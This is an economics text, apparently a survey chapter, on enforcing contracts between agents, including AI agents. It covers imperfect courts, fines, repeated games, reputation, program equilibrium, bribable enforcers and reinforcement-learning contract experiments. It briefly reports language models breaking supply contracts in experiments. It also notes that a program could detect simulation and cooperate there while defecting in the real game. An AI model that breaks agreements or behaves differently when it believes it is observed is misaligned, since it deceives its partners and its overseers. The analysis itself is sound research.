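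### A sale in which the buyer pays after delivery

In many deals one party performs before the other. Suppose a seller spends 3 to make and deliver goods worth 5 to the buyer, who has agreed to pay 4 afterwards. If he pays, each gains 1. The seller knows who owes her money, and Polinsky and Shavell suggest that such knowledge may explain why societies leave contract enforcement mainly to private lawsuits. Her difficulty is proving the debt and collecting it.

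Suppose a court recovers the price, and nothing more, with probability p. The buyer loses 4 if he pays and 4p on average if he doesn't, so he withholds payment whenever p is below 1, even at 0.99. The seller foresees this and delivers if the 4p she expects to recover covers her cost of 3, which requires p to be at least 3/4.

Breach and lost trade therefore begin at different values of p. When p is 0.8, the buyer breaches every time, but the sale goes ahead. He gains 1.8 on average and she gains 0.2, for the same total of 2 as under a perfect court. When p is 0.7, the seller would lose 0.2 on average, so she refuses the contract. There is then no breach, but they forgo the whole gain of 2. Judged by breach rate alone, the second court would look better than the first. The same caution applies to experiments such as the one in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and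 Zimmermann, 2026), where language models broke supply contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes.

To make the buyer pay on time, the court has to take more than the price. If it also awards damages d to the seller, the buyer pays when

p(4 + d) ≥ 4.

(At exactly 4 he is indifferent, and the example assumes that he pays.) The damages must be at least 1 if p is 0.8, 4 if p is 0.5, and 36 if p is 0.1. Both parties' decisions depend on the amount the seller can expect to recover in court:

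| Expected recovery, p(4 + d) | What the seller does | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Refuses to deliver | Gets no goods |
| From 3 to just below 4 | Delivers | Withholds payment |
| 4 or more | Delivers | Pays on time |

Large damages can deter honest buyers when the court makes mistakes. Suppose the court catches one non-payer in five and awards the seller 30, but also orders one honest buyer in twenty to pay that sum on top of the price. Paying costs the buyer 4 but lowers the expected award against him from 6 to 1.5, so it is still better than withholding. But the expected award of 1.5 is more than his gain of 1 from the sale, so he won't buy at this price. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities. A lower price might persuade the buyer to buy, and the seller could afford one because she receives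 the mistaken awards.

### Contracts that leave one party nothing to spare

At a price of 4, the seller delivers even if the court fails a quarter of the time, because her profit when she is paid covers the risk that she won't be. The contracts in the reward-transfer theorem give the other party no such profit, because the proposer keeps the entire gain. If the buyer makes the proposal, he offers a price of 3 and the seller gains nothing. She accepts only if payment is certain, because any chance of not being paid gives her an expected loss.

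The same holds for any agent whose contract gives it exactly its refusal payoff dᵢ, including a payment T. If T arrives only with probability r, the agent can expect dᵢ − (1 − r)T. This is less than it gets by refusing, so it will refuse unless the proposer raises the payment to T/r. When r is 0.9, the price of 3 has to rise to about 3.33. When r is 0.5, it has to rise to 6, which is more than the goods are worth. The deal could still work if the parties expected the buyer to withhold payment and the court to recover 6 half the time. The seller would then break even and the buyer would gain 2 on average, provided that he had 6 for the court to take.

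The party that makes the offer can better bear the risk of default. A seller who proposes the contract asks for 5 and keeps the whole gain of 2. At that price, she delivers as long as p is at least 0.6.

Default is less of a problem for penalties that nobody expects to pay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a signing transfer, the second player is owed nothing if both cooperate, so a small risk of default on the fine of 1.5 doesn't lower its payoff while p stays above 2/3. Below that, both would defect, and the second player would get −3 after paying 1 to sign, so it would refuse. The theorem's result can therefore hold despite some default on penalties, if they are large enough. But if a party is indifferent to signing and is owed a payment when everything goes as planned, any default on that payment means that the terms must change or the party will refuse.

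### How far larger fines can replace detection

If a larger fine makes up for a lower chance of collection, an enforcer might save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. Becker (1974) worked out this argument for criminal law in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. For risk-neutral offenders, only the product of the fine and the probability of having to pay it matters. An authority that halves the probability and doubles the fine deters just as many of them and spends less on police and courts. In this case, society's total loss is lowest when the probability is close to zero and the fine is very large.

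Becker cited evidence that actual offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his model means that they like taking risks. A small chance of a huge fine deters such people less than a larger chance of a moderate one. Very high fines create a different problem for people who dislike risk. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the burden of bearing this risk can outweigh the savings on enforcement.

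A more basic limit is how much the debtor has. If the court can take no more than b, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires p to exceed 1/b when there are no wrongful fines, however large the stated fine. In the sale, p must be at least 4/b if that cap includes the price.

| Most the enforcer can take | Dilemma: p must exceed | Sale: p must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
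| 2 | 0.5 | Impossible |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Larger deposits reduce the need for detection, but the owner can't use the money for anything else. If tying up money costs a player 5 per cent of the amount, a deposit of 20 costs 1, which is as much as the player gains from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The standard result is that the best fine may be a person's entire wealth. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, Polinsky and Shavell (1991) show that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally less than the richest people have and may be less than most people have. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an enforcer that checks all agents at the same rate must check often enough to deter the poorest. If some agents can deposit 20 and others only 1.5, the enforcer must catch more than two thirds of defectors to deter everyone,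 even though catching just over one in twenty would deter the richer agents.

If an enforcer takes the whole deposit for every breach, an agent that delivers a day late loses as much as one that never delivers. The remedy is to set lower penalties for less harmful acts so that offenders still have a reason to avoid worse ones, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence in their survey. But a lower penalty for late delivery deters it only if the chance of catching it is higher. When collateral is limited, an enforcer may need better detection to deter both breaches.

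Designers of markets for AI agents face the same choices. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an economy in which an agent's spending limit depends on how well it performs in robustness tests. The paper lists compute bonds as one possible means of enforcement. An agent would deposit processor time or other computing resources and forfeit them if it violated a contract. The paper leaves the detailed design to later work, and its theorems assume that the chosen mechanism applies the spending limits faithfully.

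### Delay, exit and renegotiation

Even a fine that is certain to be paid deters less if it comes late, because agents usually value a future loss less than an immediate one. If an agent discounts payments by a factor of δ per step, a fine due after n steps is worth only δⁿ times its amount when the agent decides. Suppose an agent would gain 1 by defecting but would then have to pay a fine of 1.5, and δ is 0.95. If the fine is due seven steps after the defection, it is worth about 1.05 and deters the agent. If it is due after eight steps, it is worth just under 1, and the agent defects. With a δ of 0.99, the same fine would deter the agent at delays of up to 40 steps.

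If an agent can abandon its account and open another at a cost of x, a fine can cost it at most x plus the deposit it leaves behind. Before signing, a good alternative elsewhere also raises the payoff an agent needs to accept a contract. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* notes that a traveller may compare the contract with an option outside the app. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a second player that could get −1.2 elsewhere would pay at most 0.2 to sign, rather than the full 1.

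Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) study a seller who has private information about its costs and can breach a continuing contract. A high-cost seller may be tempted to trade large volumes at high prices early on and then leave, a strategy they call "take-the-money-and-run". Their optimal contract prevents this by postponing payments and starting with small volumes that grow over time.

Instalments can offer similar protection within a single deal. Suppose the court can take at most 4 from the buyer in the sale. Collection must then be certain (p = 1) to make him pay the full price of 4. If the seller instead delivers half the goods at a time and waits for 2 before sending the rest, the buyer gains only 2 by withholding a payment, while the court can still take 4. He therefore pays if p is at least 0.5, assuming that half the goods are worth half as much to him.

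Renegotiation can weaken a contract even when the court never fails. The existing agreement determines what each party gets if the new talks break down, which *Relational Contracting, Negotiation* calls the disagreement point. Suppose the court always recovers the price of 4, but suing costs the seller 1. If the buyer withholds payment, a lawsuit would leave her with 3 and cost him 4, so both would prefer to settle for something in between, such as 3.5. A buyer who foresees this settlement withholds the 4 and ends up paying 3.5. The seller still delivers, because delivery costs her 3 and she makes 0.5. If suing cost her more than 2, splitting the difference would leave her with less than 3, and she would refuse the deal. If the court made the buyer pay her legal costs of 1 as well as the price, she would not settle for less than 4, so he would pay on time.

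In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players have no shared reason to cancel a fine after someone has defected. The fine moves 1.5 from the defector to the injured player, so cancelling it would hurt the injured player as much as it helped the defector. Both would gain from a settlement only if collecting the fine were costly.

### When someone has to decide to enforce

So far p has been a fixed number, but often somebody must decide whether enforcement is worth its cost. In the sale, the seller sues only if the lawsuit costs less than the p(4 + d) she expects to recover. If it costs more, the buyer knows she won't sue and can keep both the goods and the money, so she doesn't deliver, however reliable the court would have been.

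Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, model enforcement as a decision. They find that when the parties have limited ability to commit in advance to decisions they may later regret, the best contract is simple debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender goes to court if it isn't paid. If they can commit fully, the best contract is stochastic, meaning that it leaves some decisions to chance.

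A simplified loan shows why commitment matters. A borrower owes 6, and its business brings in either 10 or 2, but the lender can't see which. The lender can pay a court 1 to seize whatever the borrower still has. Under simple debt, a borrower with 10 pays the 6 and keeps 4, since paying nothing would mean losing everything. A borrower with 2 can't pay the 6, so it pays nothing. The lender then goes to court, because recovering 2 is worth the fee of 1. The lender doesn't need to commit to this in advance, but it has to pay the fee every time the business does badly.

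Random checks would be cheaper. Suppose a borrower who claims to have only 2 must hand it over, and the lender then goes to court half the time. A borrower with 10 who lied would keep 8 if not taken to court and nothing otherwise. That averages 4, no better than honesty, so checking slightly more often would make honesty strictly better. But if every borrower is honest, those who claim to have 2 have already handed over everything they have. A lender who takes them to court pays 1 and recovers nothing, so it would rather skip the check. If borrowers expect this, they have no reason to be honest.

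A computer program that selects cases at random can carry out these unprofitable checks, as long as the lender can't switch it off. Automated enforcement may therefore make possible some contracts that a human creditor could not credibly offer. This advantage comes from the commitment, and the program would still need access to the evidence and the borrower's money.

The parties can also influence the probability of enforcement when they write the contract. Clearer terms and better records make a court more likely to enforce an agreement, but they cost money. Kvaløy and Olsen (2012), in *Incentive provision when contracting is costly*, model this choice and find that it matters even in one-off contracts. Higher contracting costs do not always weaken incentives, and the parties may respond by increasing the rewards for performance.

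In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players would want to buy either just enough enforcement or none. With a fine of 1.5, they gain nothing from spending on p until it passes 2/3, and nothing from spending more after that. Cooperation raises their joint payoff by 2, so they would pay for enforcement only if reaching that threshold cost less than 2. If it cost more, they would do better without a contract, even though a perfectly enforced one would have made both cooperate.

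## Agreements without an outside enforcer, and enforcers with interests of their own

Two players who will never meet again have no reason to keep a promise that nobody enforces. If two players deal with each other repeatedly, each can respond to a breach by refusing to cooperate afterwards, and the fear of losing that cooperation may keep both honest. According to Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party stops keeping an agreement only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. An agreement that both parties keep for this reason is self-enforcing and needs no court or deposit.

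### Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the players play the Prisoner's Dilemma at every step without a contract. Both cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect forever. Defecting against a cooperator again gains a player 1, but at every later step it gets −2 rather than −1, a loss of 1. If it discounts payoffs by a factor of δ per step, these losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), at the moment of choice. The player therefore cooperates if

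δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

(At exactly 1/2 it is indifferent, and the examples here assume that an indifferent player keeps the agreement.) The threat is credible because a player whose partner will always defect can do no better than defect too.

The discount factor δ reflects both impatience and the chance that the players will not meet again. Players who care equally about early and late payoffs, but have a 40 per cent chance of parting for good after each step, have a δ of 0.6. A known last step is a bigger problem. Nobody can punish a defection at the last step, so both players defect there. They will do so whatever happened earlier, so nobody can punish a defection at the step before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so both players defect from the start.

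False alarms have the same effect as a shorter future. If the players have a 10 per cent chance at each step of wrongly concluding that one of them has defected, δ must be at least 0.56, and cooperation lasts only ten steps on average. A punishment that ended after a few steps would let them resume cooperating, but would deter defection less.

A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect at every step, both will defect however patient they are. In the reward-transfer theorem, by contrast, every equilibrium has the highest joint payoff. Economists who study repeated dealings therefore ask which outcomes an agreement could sustain. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) work out every sequence of wages and performance that a self-enforcing agreement between a firm and an employee can support. In an earlier model by Shapiro and Stiglitz, making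 such an agreement self-enforcing led to involuntary unemployment, but MacLeod and Malcomson show that other kinds of agreement can also be self-enforcing.

An informal agreement also depends on how the parties divide the gains, because each must have something to lose by breaking it. In the theorem's contract, the proposer leaves the other player with −2, the same as it would get by refusing. Suppose the players tried to copy that division informally, with the second player handing over 1 at every step. The second player would get −2 each time if it kept the agreement, but 0 once and −2 from then on if it defected and kept its money, so it would break the agreement whatever its δ. It would keep an agreement to hand over 0.5 at every step if its δ was at least 0.75. Halac (2012) states the general principle that the value of the relationship limits the payments each party can credibly promise.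 Guaranteed enforcement removes this limit, which allows the theorem's proposer to take all the gains.

### When an enforced contract supports trust and when it undermines it

Many parties rely on courts and trust together. Suppose an enforcer fines defectors, but the fine a defector can expect to pay, f, is less than 1. In a single deal, as the previous section showed, such a fine doesn't change what the players do. In a repeated game it reduces the gain from defecting to 1 − f. The later loss is still 1 per step, because the fines cancel when both players defect. Cooperation now requires

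δ ≥ (1 − f)/(2 − f).

With an expected fine of 0.5, δ must be at least 1/3 to sustain cooperation. The fine of 1.5 that was imposed 60 per cent of the time, worth 0.9 on average, lowers the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.09. When players meet repeatedly, every improvement in weak enforcement makes cooperation easier to sustain.

Enforcement can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a monitoring company offers to guarantee cooperation for a fee of 0.2 per player per step, so that each player gets −1.2. While the players trust each other they don't need the company, and each gets −1. After a breach they no longer trust each other, but they can hire the company and get −1.2 rather than −2. A defector therefore loses only 0.2 at each later step, and cooperation without the company requires

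0.2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 0.83.

Players with a δ of 0.7 could cooperate on trust alone if the company did not exist. But because they can hire it, each would do better by defecting once and hiring the company afterwards, so neither can trust the other and they have to hire it from the start. Each ends up 0.2 worse off at every step, even though the company enforces its contracts perfectly.

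This argument assumes that the players would hire the company after a breach. They could restore the old punishment by vowing never to hire it, but the vow is hard to believe because both would gain 0.8 per step by breaking it.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993; journal version 1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found both effects in a model of employment. A worker may contribute something worth 1 to a firm. The firm and the worker can both tell whether the worker has done so, but a court can't. The firm promises a bonus for the contribution and decides afterwards whether to pay. It pays only if the bonus is no larger than the present value of the profit it would lose once workers stopped trusting it. In the paper's numerical example, a firm with an interest rate of 5 per cent per period can credibly promise a bonus of 1, the contribution's full value.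 At 7 per cent, it can promise no more than about 0.89. At 10 per cent, it can't credibly promise any bonus.

Baker and colleagues then add a measure that a court can verify but that poorly reflects the worker's contribution, such as the quantity of output without its quality. H.J. Heinz used such a measure when it paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady earnings growth by manipulating the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance.

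The effect of the measure on the informal bonus depends on the measure's accuracy. If it is nearly perfect, a firm that breaks its promise can switch to an enforced contract and lose little, so workers won't believe any informal promise. With an interest rate of 8 per cent, the model's formulas imply that the largest credible bonus rises from zero to about 0.74 as the measure gets less accurate, peaking where an enforced contract alone would only just break even. With a less accurate measure than this, a firm that loses its workers' trust has to close. A poor measure still makes an honest firm slightly more profitable, which gives it more to lose. As the measure becomes useless, this gain disappears and the largest credible bonus falls towards 0.69.

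The harmful effect is therefore strongest when the enforced contract is good enough to replace trust. Baker and colleagues note that it might not be, because enforced contracts often depend on unwritten understandings, such as a promise not to raise the worker's targets after a good year. An employer that has broken its word may find that nobody will sign even an enforced contract with it.

### Reputation among strangers

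Most agents in a large market rarely meet the same partner twice, so an agent that is cheated may never get the chance to retaliate. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) study how merchants in medieval Europe could still have trusted each other. Each trade in their model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and adding 2 to every payoff in the running example makes it one of these trades.

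Suppose first that every trader knows what every other trader has done. Anyone who cheats is cheated in return by the honest trader they meet next. After accepting this punishment, the offender is in good standing again. In the running example, a trader who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 at the next step, when they get −3 rather than −1. Cheating brings no net gain if 2δ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 1/2, as with a single regular partner. The honest trader has a reason to punish, since cheating the offender is profitable. In more general versions of the model, traders who fail to punish are punished themselves.

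Milgrom and colleagues prove that if no two traders ever meet twice and nobody knows a partner's past, everyone cheats in every trade, however much they care about the future.

Their remedy is a judge who keeps records but cannot seize anything. Before trading, each party pays a fee to ask the judge whether the other has unpaid damages on record. If one party cheats, the victim can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge, who is assumed to discover the truth, awards damages. The cheat may refuse to pay, but the judge then records the debt, and nobody will trade honestly with the cheat again. A trader who skipped the inquiry can't complain afterwards, so partners will cheat them. This rule gives traders a reason to pay for information that also protects others.

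Suppose an inquiry costs 0.2. An honest trader then gets −1.2 at each step and an excluded one gets −2, so exclusion costs 0.8 per step. A cheat who owes damages of 1.5 will pay if

0.8 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, which means δ ≥ 0.65.

A defector who would have kept the 1.5 in a single deal now pays it voluntarily to keep trading. The damages must also be at least 1 to deter cheating, and large enough to make complaining worth the cost.

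In this system, a judge can't make up for weak powers by imposing heavy penalties. With an award of 4, a cheat would pay only if δ were at least 0.83, and would otherwise leave. Judges at the Champagne fairs, major international markets of the 12th and 13th centuries, likewise had to keep awards below the value of attending future fairs.

In the model, honest trade can be an equilibrium despite high costs if traders are patient. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, an inquiry costs a third of an honest trade's profit, and a complaint costs three times that profit. Half of any damages are lost in the transfer. Honest trade is still an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9.

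Reputation also works only if traders keep stable identities. Suppose a trader can pay 0.3 to return under a new name, and others trust newcomers as much as established traders. If cheating gains 1, the trader can cheat, abandon the debt and come out 0.7 ahead. A new name would have to cost at least 1 to prevent this. To make returning less profitable, a market can charge newcomers, or its traders can trust them less at first, but either measure also burdens honest newcomers.

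The records must also cover everywhere a trader can do business. Milgrom and colleagues admit that their model has only one trading centre. A merchant could cheat at a small fair and then return to Champagne with their right to trade there intact.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs jailed merchants who cheated there. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the theorems still show that a record-keeper with no power to use force could support honest trade, but the fairs are not evidence that this happened.

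### Programs that read each other

Software agents without a shared past could also make their promises believable by showing each other the code that makes their decisions. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace this idea to a 1988 article by Howard and credit Tennenholtz with formalizing it further in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action.

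Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets −1. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets −2 at best. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once and nobody pays a fine.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle". If each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, an extra space in one makes both defect, even if they would otherwise behave identically. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run the opponent's code instead of comparing its text, so that opponents that behave the same are treated the same.

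In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) had proposed a simple program of this kind. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without checking. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this program and does what the simulated opponent does. Without the unconditional cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

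In the running example, an opponent that always defects gets 0 with probability ε and −2 otherwise, or −2(1 − ε) on average. If 1 − ε is at least 1/2, this is no better than the −1 from cooperating. The repeated game has the same threshold, with δ in place of 1 − ε.

This program relies on an accurate simulation. An opponent that could detect the simulation might cooperate in it and defect in the real game. Like repetition, reading code leaves the players with many possible equilibria, including one in which both programs always defect.

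Commitments that depend on what others do can also harm outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats legal contracts as an example, since each party commits to honor the contract only if the other does. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. In some pricing games, such promises make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, so customers pay more because the sellers cooperate.

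Program equilibrium also assumes that the code each player shows is the code that runs. A player who shows the cooperative program but runs one that always defects gets 0 rather than the −1 from cooperating. Suppose a check before play detects the substitution with probability v, and the honest player's program then defects. The cheat gets −2v on average, so cheating is no better than cooperating if v is at least 1/2. Someone must carry out this check, and if both programs run on one machine, its operator can compare them with the programs the players saw, but both players must then trust the operator. For a language-model agent, the check would have to cover the model's numerical weights, its instructions and the tools it can use, because changing any of these can change what it does.

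The operator doesn't have to collect fines, but it still observes the players and prevents them from escaping their commitments. It may also have reasons to do these jobs dishonestly.

### The enforcer as a player

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) rejects the common claim that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. The definition only requires that no player gain by switching to another strategy that the rules allow. He therefore distinguishes the legal game, which contains only permitted moves, from the true game, which contains every move that people can actually make.

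Under the contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can legally cooperate, or defect and pay 1.5. The true game also includes illegal moves: a player can defect and hide the money, forge the record or bribe the enforcer. Hurwicz counts enforcement as successful if illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones.

*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) makes a similar point about the original story of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent, and the payoff table takes these sentences as given. But the sentences depend on a judge who orders them and jailers who carry them out, and neither appears in the table. Passing a law doesn't change what any of these people can physically do. The paper therefore describes laws as cheap talk, meaning statements with no direct effect on payoffs, and argues that laws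 work by coordinating what people expect from one another.

People can treat a rule as law when it isn't, or ignore a rule that is. After the United States took California from Mexico, Mexican law was no longer in force, but people there kept applying it for a long time. Connecticut banned contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly.

In a simulation, accepting a contract directly changes the payoffs. A contract between deployed agents is more like a law, because its text has no effect unless the people and programs that control the money act on it.

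Even an enforcer that wants to do good may have to restrain itself to keep its authority. In one example by Mailath and colleagues, a court decides whether to announce a speed limit. Prudent drivers want to obey only if at least half of all drivers do, and reckless drivers never obey. Reckless drivers make up one third of drivers in good periods and two thirds in bad ones, and only the court knows which period it is. In a bad period, the court may be tempted to announce a limit anyway, because the roads are safer even if only a third of drivers slow down. But the reckless majority would ignore the limit, and the prudent drivers would never obey the court again.

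Mailath and colleagues calculate that the court resists this temptation if its discount factor δ is at least 2/3. They count the payoff when everyone speeds as 0, but by their formula it is 1. With the payoff corrected to 1, a slightly less patient court would also resist.

If enforcers need supervision, their supervisors may need it too, seemingly without end. Hurwicz offers several solutions. Some enforcement is mechanical, such as spikes that slash the tires of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest and powerful enough to make others follow the rules. Voters can dismiss an official who tolerates corruption, even if everyone in office is selfish. Three guards could also watch one another in a circle, so that nobody goes unwatched. But the circle works only if watching is effective, and the guards could defeat it by agreeing to share what they steal.

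Selfish officials may expose one another's corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials set a trap that led to arrests, and the arrests helped the senior officials' careers and protected them from blame.

### What it takes to refuse a bribe

Milgrom and colleagues make their judge a player by letting the judge demand a bribe from an honest trader, under threat of falsely reporting that the trader has unpaid damages. They find an equilibrium in which traders refuse, because anyone who pays once expects the judge to demand bribes from then on. A judge who makes the threat therefore gains nothing and loses a customer. In the running example with an inquiry fee of 0.2, this equilibrium requires the traders' δ to be at least 0.69.

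Bribes from guilty traders are harder to prevent because both the trader who owes damages and the judge who would hide the debt gain from the bribe. Milgrom and colleagues consider this the most difficult case and leave it unsolved.

A simple version shows how patient the enforcer must be. Suppose an enforcer handles one case per step and earns 0.1 for each. A player who has defected owes 1.5 and offers the enforcer that amount to drop the case. If the enforcer accepts, everyone finds out and it never earns another fee. It refuses only if

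0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, which means δ ≥ 0.9375.

This calculation ignores counter-bribes. The injured player is owed the same 1.5 and would pay up to that amount for the case to go ahead, so a corrupt enforcer could take offers from both sides.

The required δ is lower for players who plan their bribes before they defect. Defecting gains a player only 1, so a player who expects to pay a bribe of 1 or more will cooperate. To deter planned defection, the enforcer only has to refuse bribes below 1, and a δ of 0.91 is enough for that. The higher figure applies to a player who has already defected, perhaps because it expected to escape notice.

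If bribery comes to light only half the time, the enforcer needs a δ of about 0.97 to refuse a bribe of 1.5. Higher fees would lower that threshold. If bribery always comes to light, an enforcer with a δ of 0.9 refuses the same bribe if it earns about 0.17 per case, while one with a δ of 0.5 has to earn 1.5. Cooperation is worth 2 per step to the players together, so the less patient enforcer would take three quarters of their gain.

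A large enforcer has more business to lose, but this protects the players only if they can detect corruption and leave after the first few cases. With 100 cases per step, the enforcer earns 10 in fees and would refuse a single bribe of 1.5 if its δ was at least 0.13. If it can accept bribes in all 100 cases before anyone reacts, it gains 150, and the required δ is 0.9375 again.

A bribe may be difficult to detect, because an injured player knows that the payment of 1.5 hasn't arrived but not whether the enforcer took a bribe or made an honest mistake. If players dismiss an enforcer after one missed payment, they will dismiss some honest ones, but if they wait for a pattern, a corrupt enforcer can take several bribes before it loses its fees.

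## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

In most reinforcement-learning experiments on contracts, the simulator enforces the contracts, and the agents can neither bribe it nor escape it. Some simulators guarantee every payment or every promised action, while others let agents withhold payment or break their promises. Nearly all of this work appeared between 2013 and 2024, and researchers trained the agents from scratch on one small game at a time.

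### A fixed rule for sharing the gains

Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, built a learning method around the coco value (short for "cooperative/competitive"), a rule for sharing the gains in a two-player game when the players can make binding agreements and side payments. The players choose the outcome with the highest joint payoff and start by splitting that payoff equally. To set the side payment, they imagine a contest in which each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. The player who would win receives half the winning margin from the other.

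In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would defect in the contest and neither would finish ahead, so under the coco value they cooperate and get −1 each. In the reward-transfer theorem, by contrast, the proposer takes the whole gain. If mutual defection gave the second player −4 instead of −2, both would still defect in the contest, but the first player would finish 2 ahead. They would still cooperate, but the second player would transfer 1 to the first, leaving the first with 0 and the second with −2.

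The second player owes this money even though nobody has misbehaved. Unlike a fine for defecting, the coco value can require a payment at every step, even while everyone cooperates. A player who has already benefited from the other's cooperation would rather keep the money.

Coco-Q extends the idea to games with many steps. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run reward from each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. Coco-Q keeps an estimate for each player and each pair of actions, and moves player i's estimate towards

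rᵢ + γCᵢ(s′),

where rᵢ is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and Cᵢ(s′) is the player's coco value in the next state. Sodomka and colleagues proved that this procedure converges. An older method, Nash-Q, looks for a Nash equilibrium in each state and converges only under very special conditions, according to *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023). One difficulty is that a game can have several Nash equilibria, but it has only one coco value. Hughes and colleagues report that Coco-Q reached the highest joint payoff in a range of grid games. The 2023 paper took up side payments in games with more than two players.

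### Formal contracts in five games

The theorem about reward-transfer contracts concerns agents that already play an equilibrium. In *Get It in Writing*, the conference version of the formal-contract paper, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tested whether agents could learn to reach equilibrium outcomes. They trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents on five games. The agents proposed and accepted contracts as in the theorem, and the simulator made every transfer. The researchers wrote the contract terms, and the agents chose only one number, θ.

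| Game | The dilemma | Terms of the contract | Range of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each of n agents gains by defecting | A defector pays θ to the others | 0 to n |
| Public Goods | Investing 1 earns the group 1.2, shared equally | An agent pays θ for each unit it does not invest | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly where few are left | An agent pays θ for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |
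| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing | The others pay θ for each piece of waste an agent removes | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance that loses 100 per step | The ambulance pays each car θ times its distance behind when the ambulance crosses | 0 to 100 |

The contracts in the first three games are fines, so nobody pays if everyone behaves well. In Cleanup and Emergency Merge, the contract pays agents for helping, so it works only if payments are made.

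The researchers compared contracts with three alternatives. In separate training, each agent maximized its own reward without a contract. In joint training, a single controller chose all the agents' actions to maximize their total reward. In gifting, agents could give each other reward at any time but could not promise to do so.

With a standard learning algorithm, agents with contracts reached the highest joint payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and came close to it in Cleanup with two agents. They did much worse in Cleanup with four or eight agents. A likely reason is that the proposer had to judge contracts while the agents were still learning how to act under them. If the other agent hasn't yet learned to clean the river, paying it to clean brings no apples at first, and the proposer may give up on a good contract.

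To address this, Christoffersen and colleagues developed a two-phase training method called MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning). For the first 90% of training, the program imposes contracts at random and the agents learn how to act under each one. It then freezes this behavior and trains the agents, which can now roughly estimate how much reward each contract would bring them, to propose and accept contracts.

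In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, agents trained with MOCA earned at least as much in total as those under joint training, except in two-agent Harvest, where agents did best when trained separately because the field was large enough for them to keep out of each other's way. In Public Goods, MOCA fell short of joint training, especially in larger groups, while contracts with the standard algorithm did not. The researchers suggest that acting well in this game is easy (an agent invests everything), so the proposer's early estimates of each contract's value were already useful.

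In joint training, the controller had to search through every combination of the agents' actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the controller often failed to find the best one. Results above joint training therefore do not mean that contracts beat the best possible outcome.

MOCA also relaxed the requirement of unanimous consent during training. To help the proposer explore, the second phase considered only whether two other agents, drawn at random each time, were willing to accept. In a group of eight, the remaining five agents' willingness was ignored for that draw.

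In the eight-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a near-optimal total reward is weak evidence that most of the agents cooperated. If all eight cooperate, each gets 8, for a total of 64. If only some cooperate, the cooperators get 0 and the defectors get 9 each, so seven defectors and one cooperator earn a total of 63. With any fine above 1, this outcome is also an equilibrium. A defector that switched to cooperating would save a fine of at most 8 but lose a reward of 9, and the lone cooperator receives the fines and would get only 1 by joining the defectors. Christoffersen and colleagues plotted total reward averaged over five runs, and 63 and 64 look almost the same on such a chart.

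### Sharing a fixed part of every reward

The contracts in these games work because the researchers knew which conduct to reward or fine. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) analyzed a simpler agreement, in which agents promise before the game starts to give one another a fixed share of their earnings. They used game theory to calculate the largest share an agent can keep while still making cooperation a dominant strategy.

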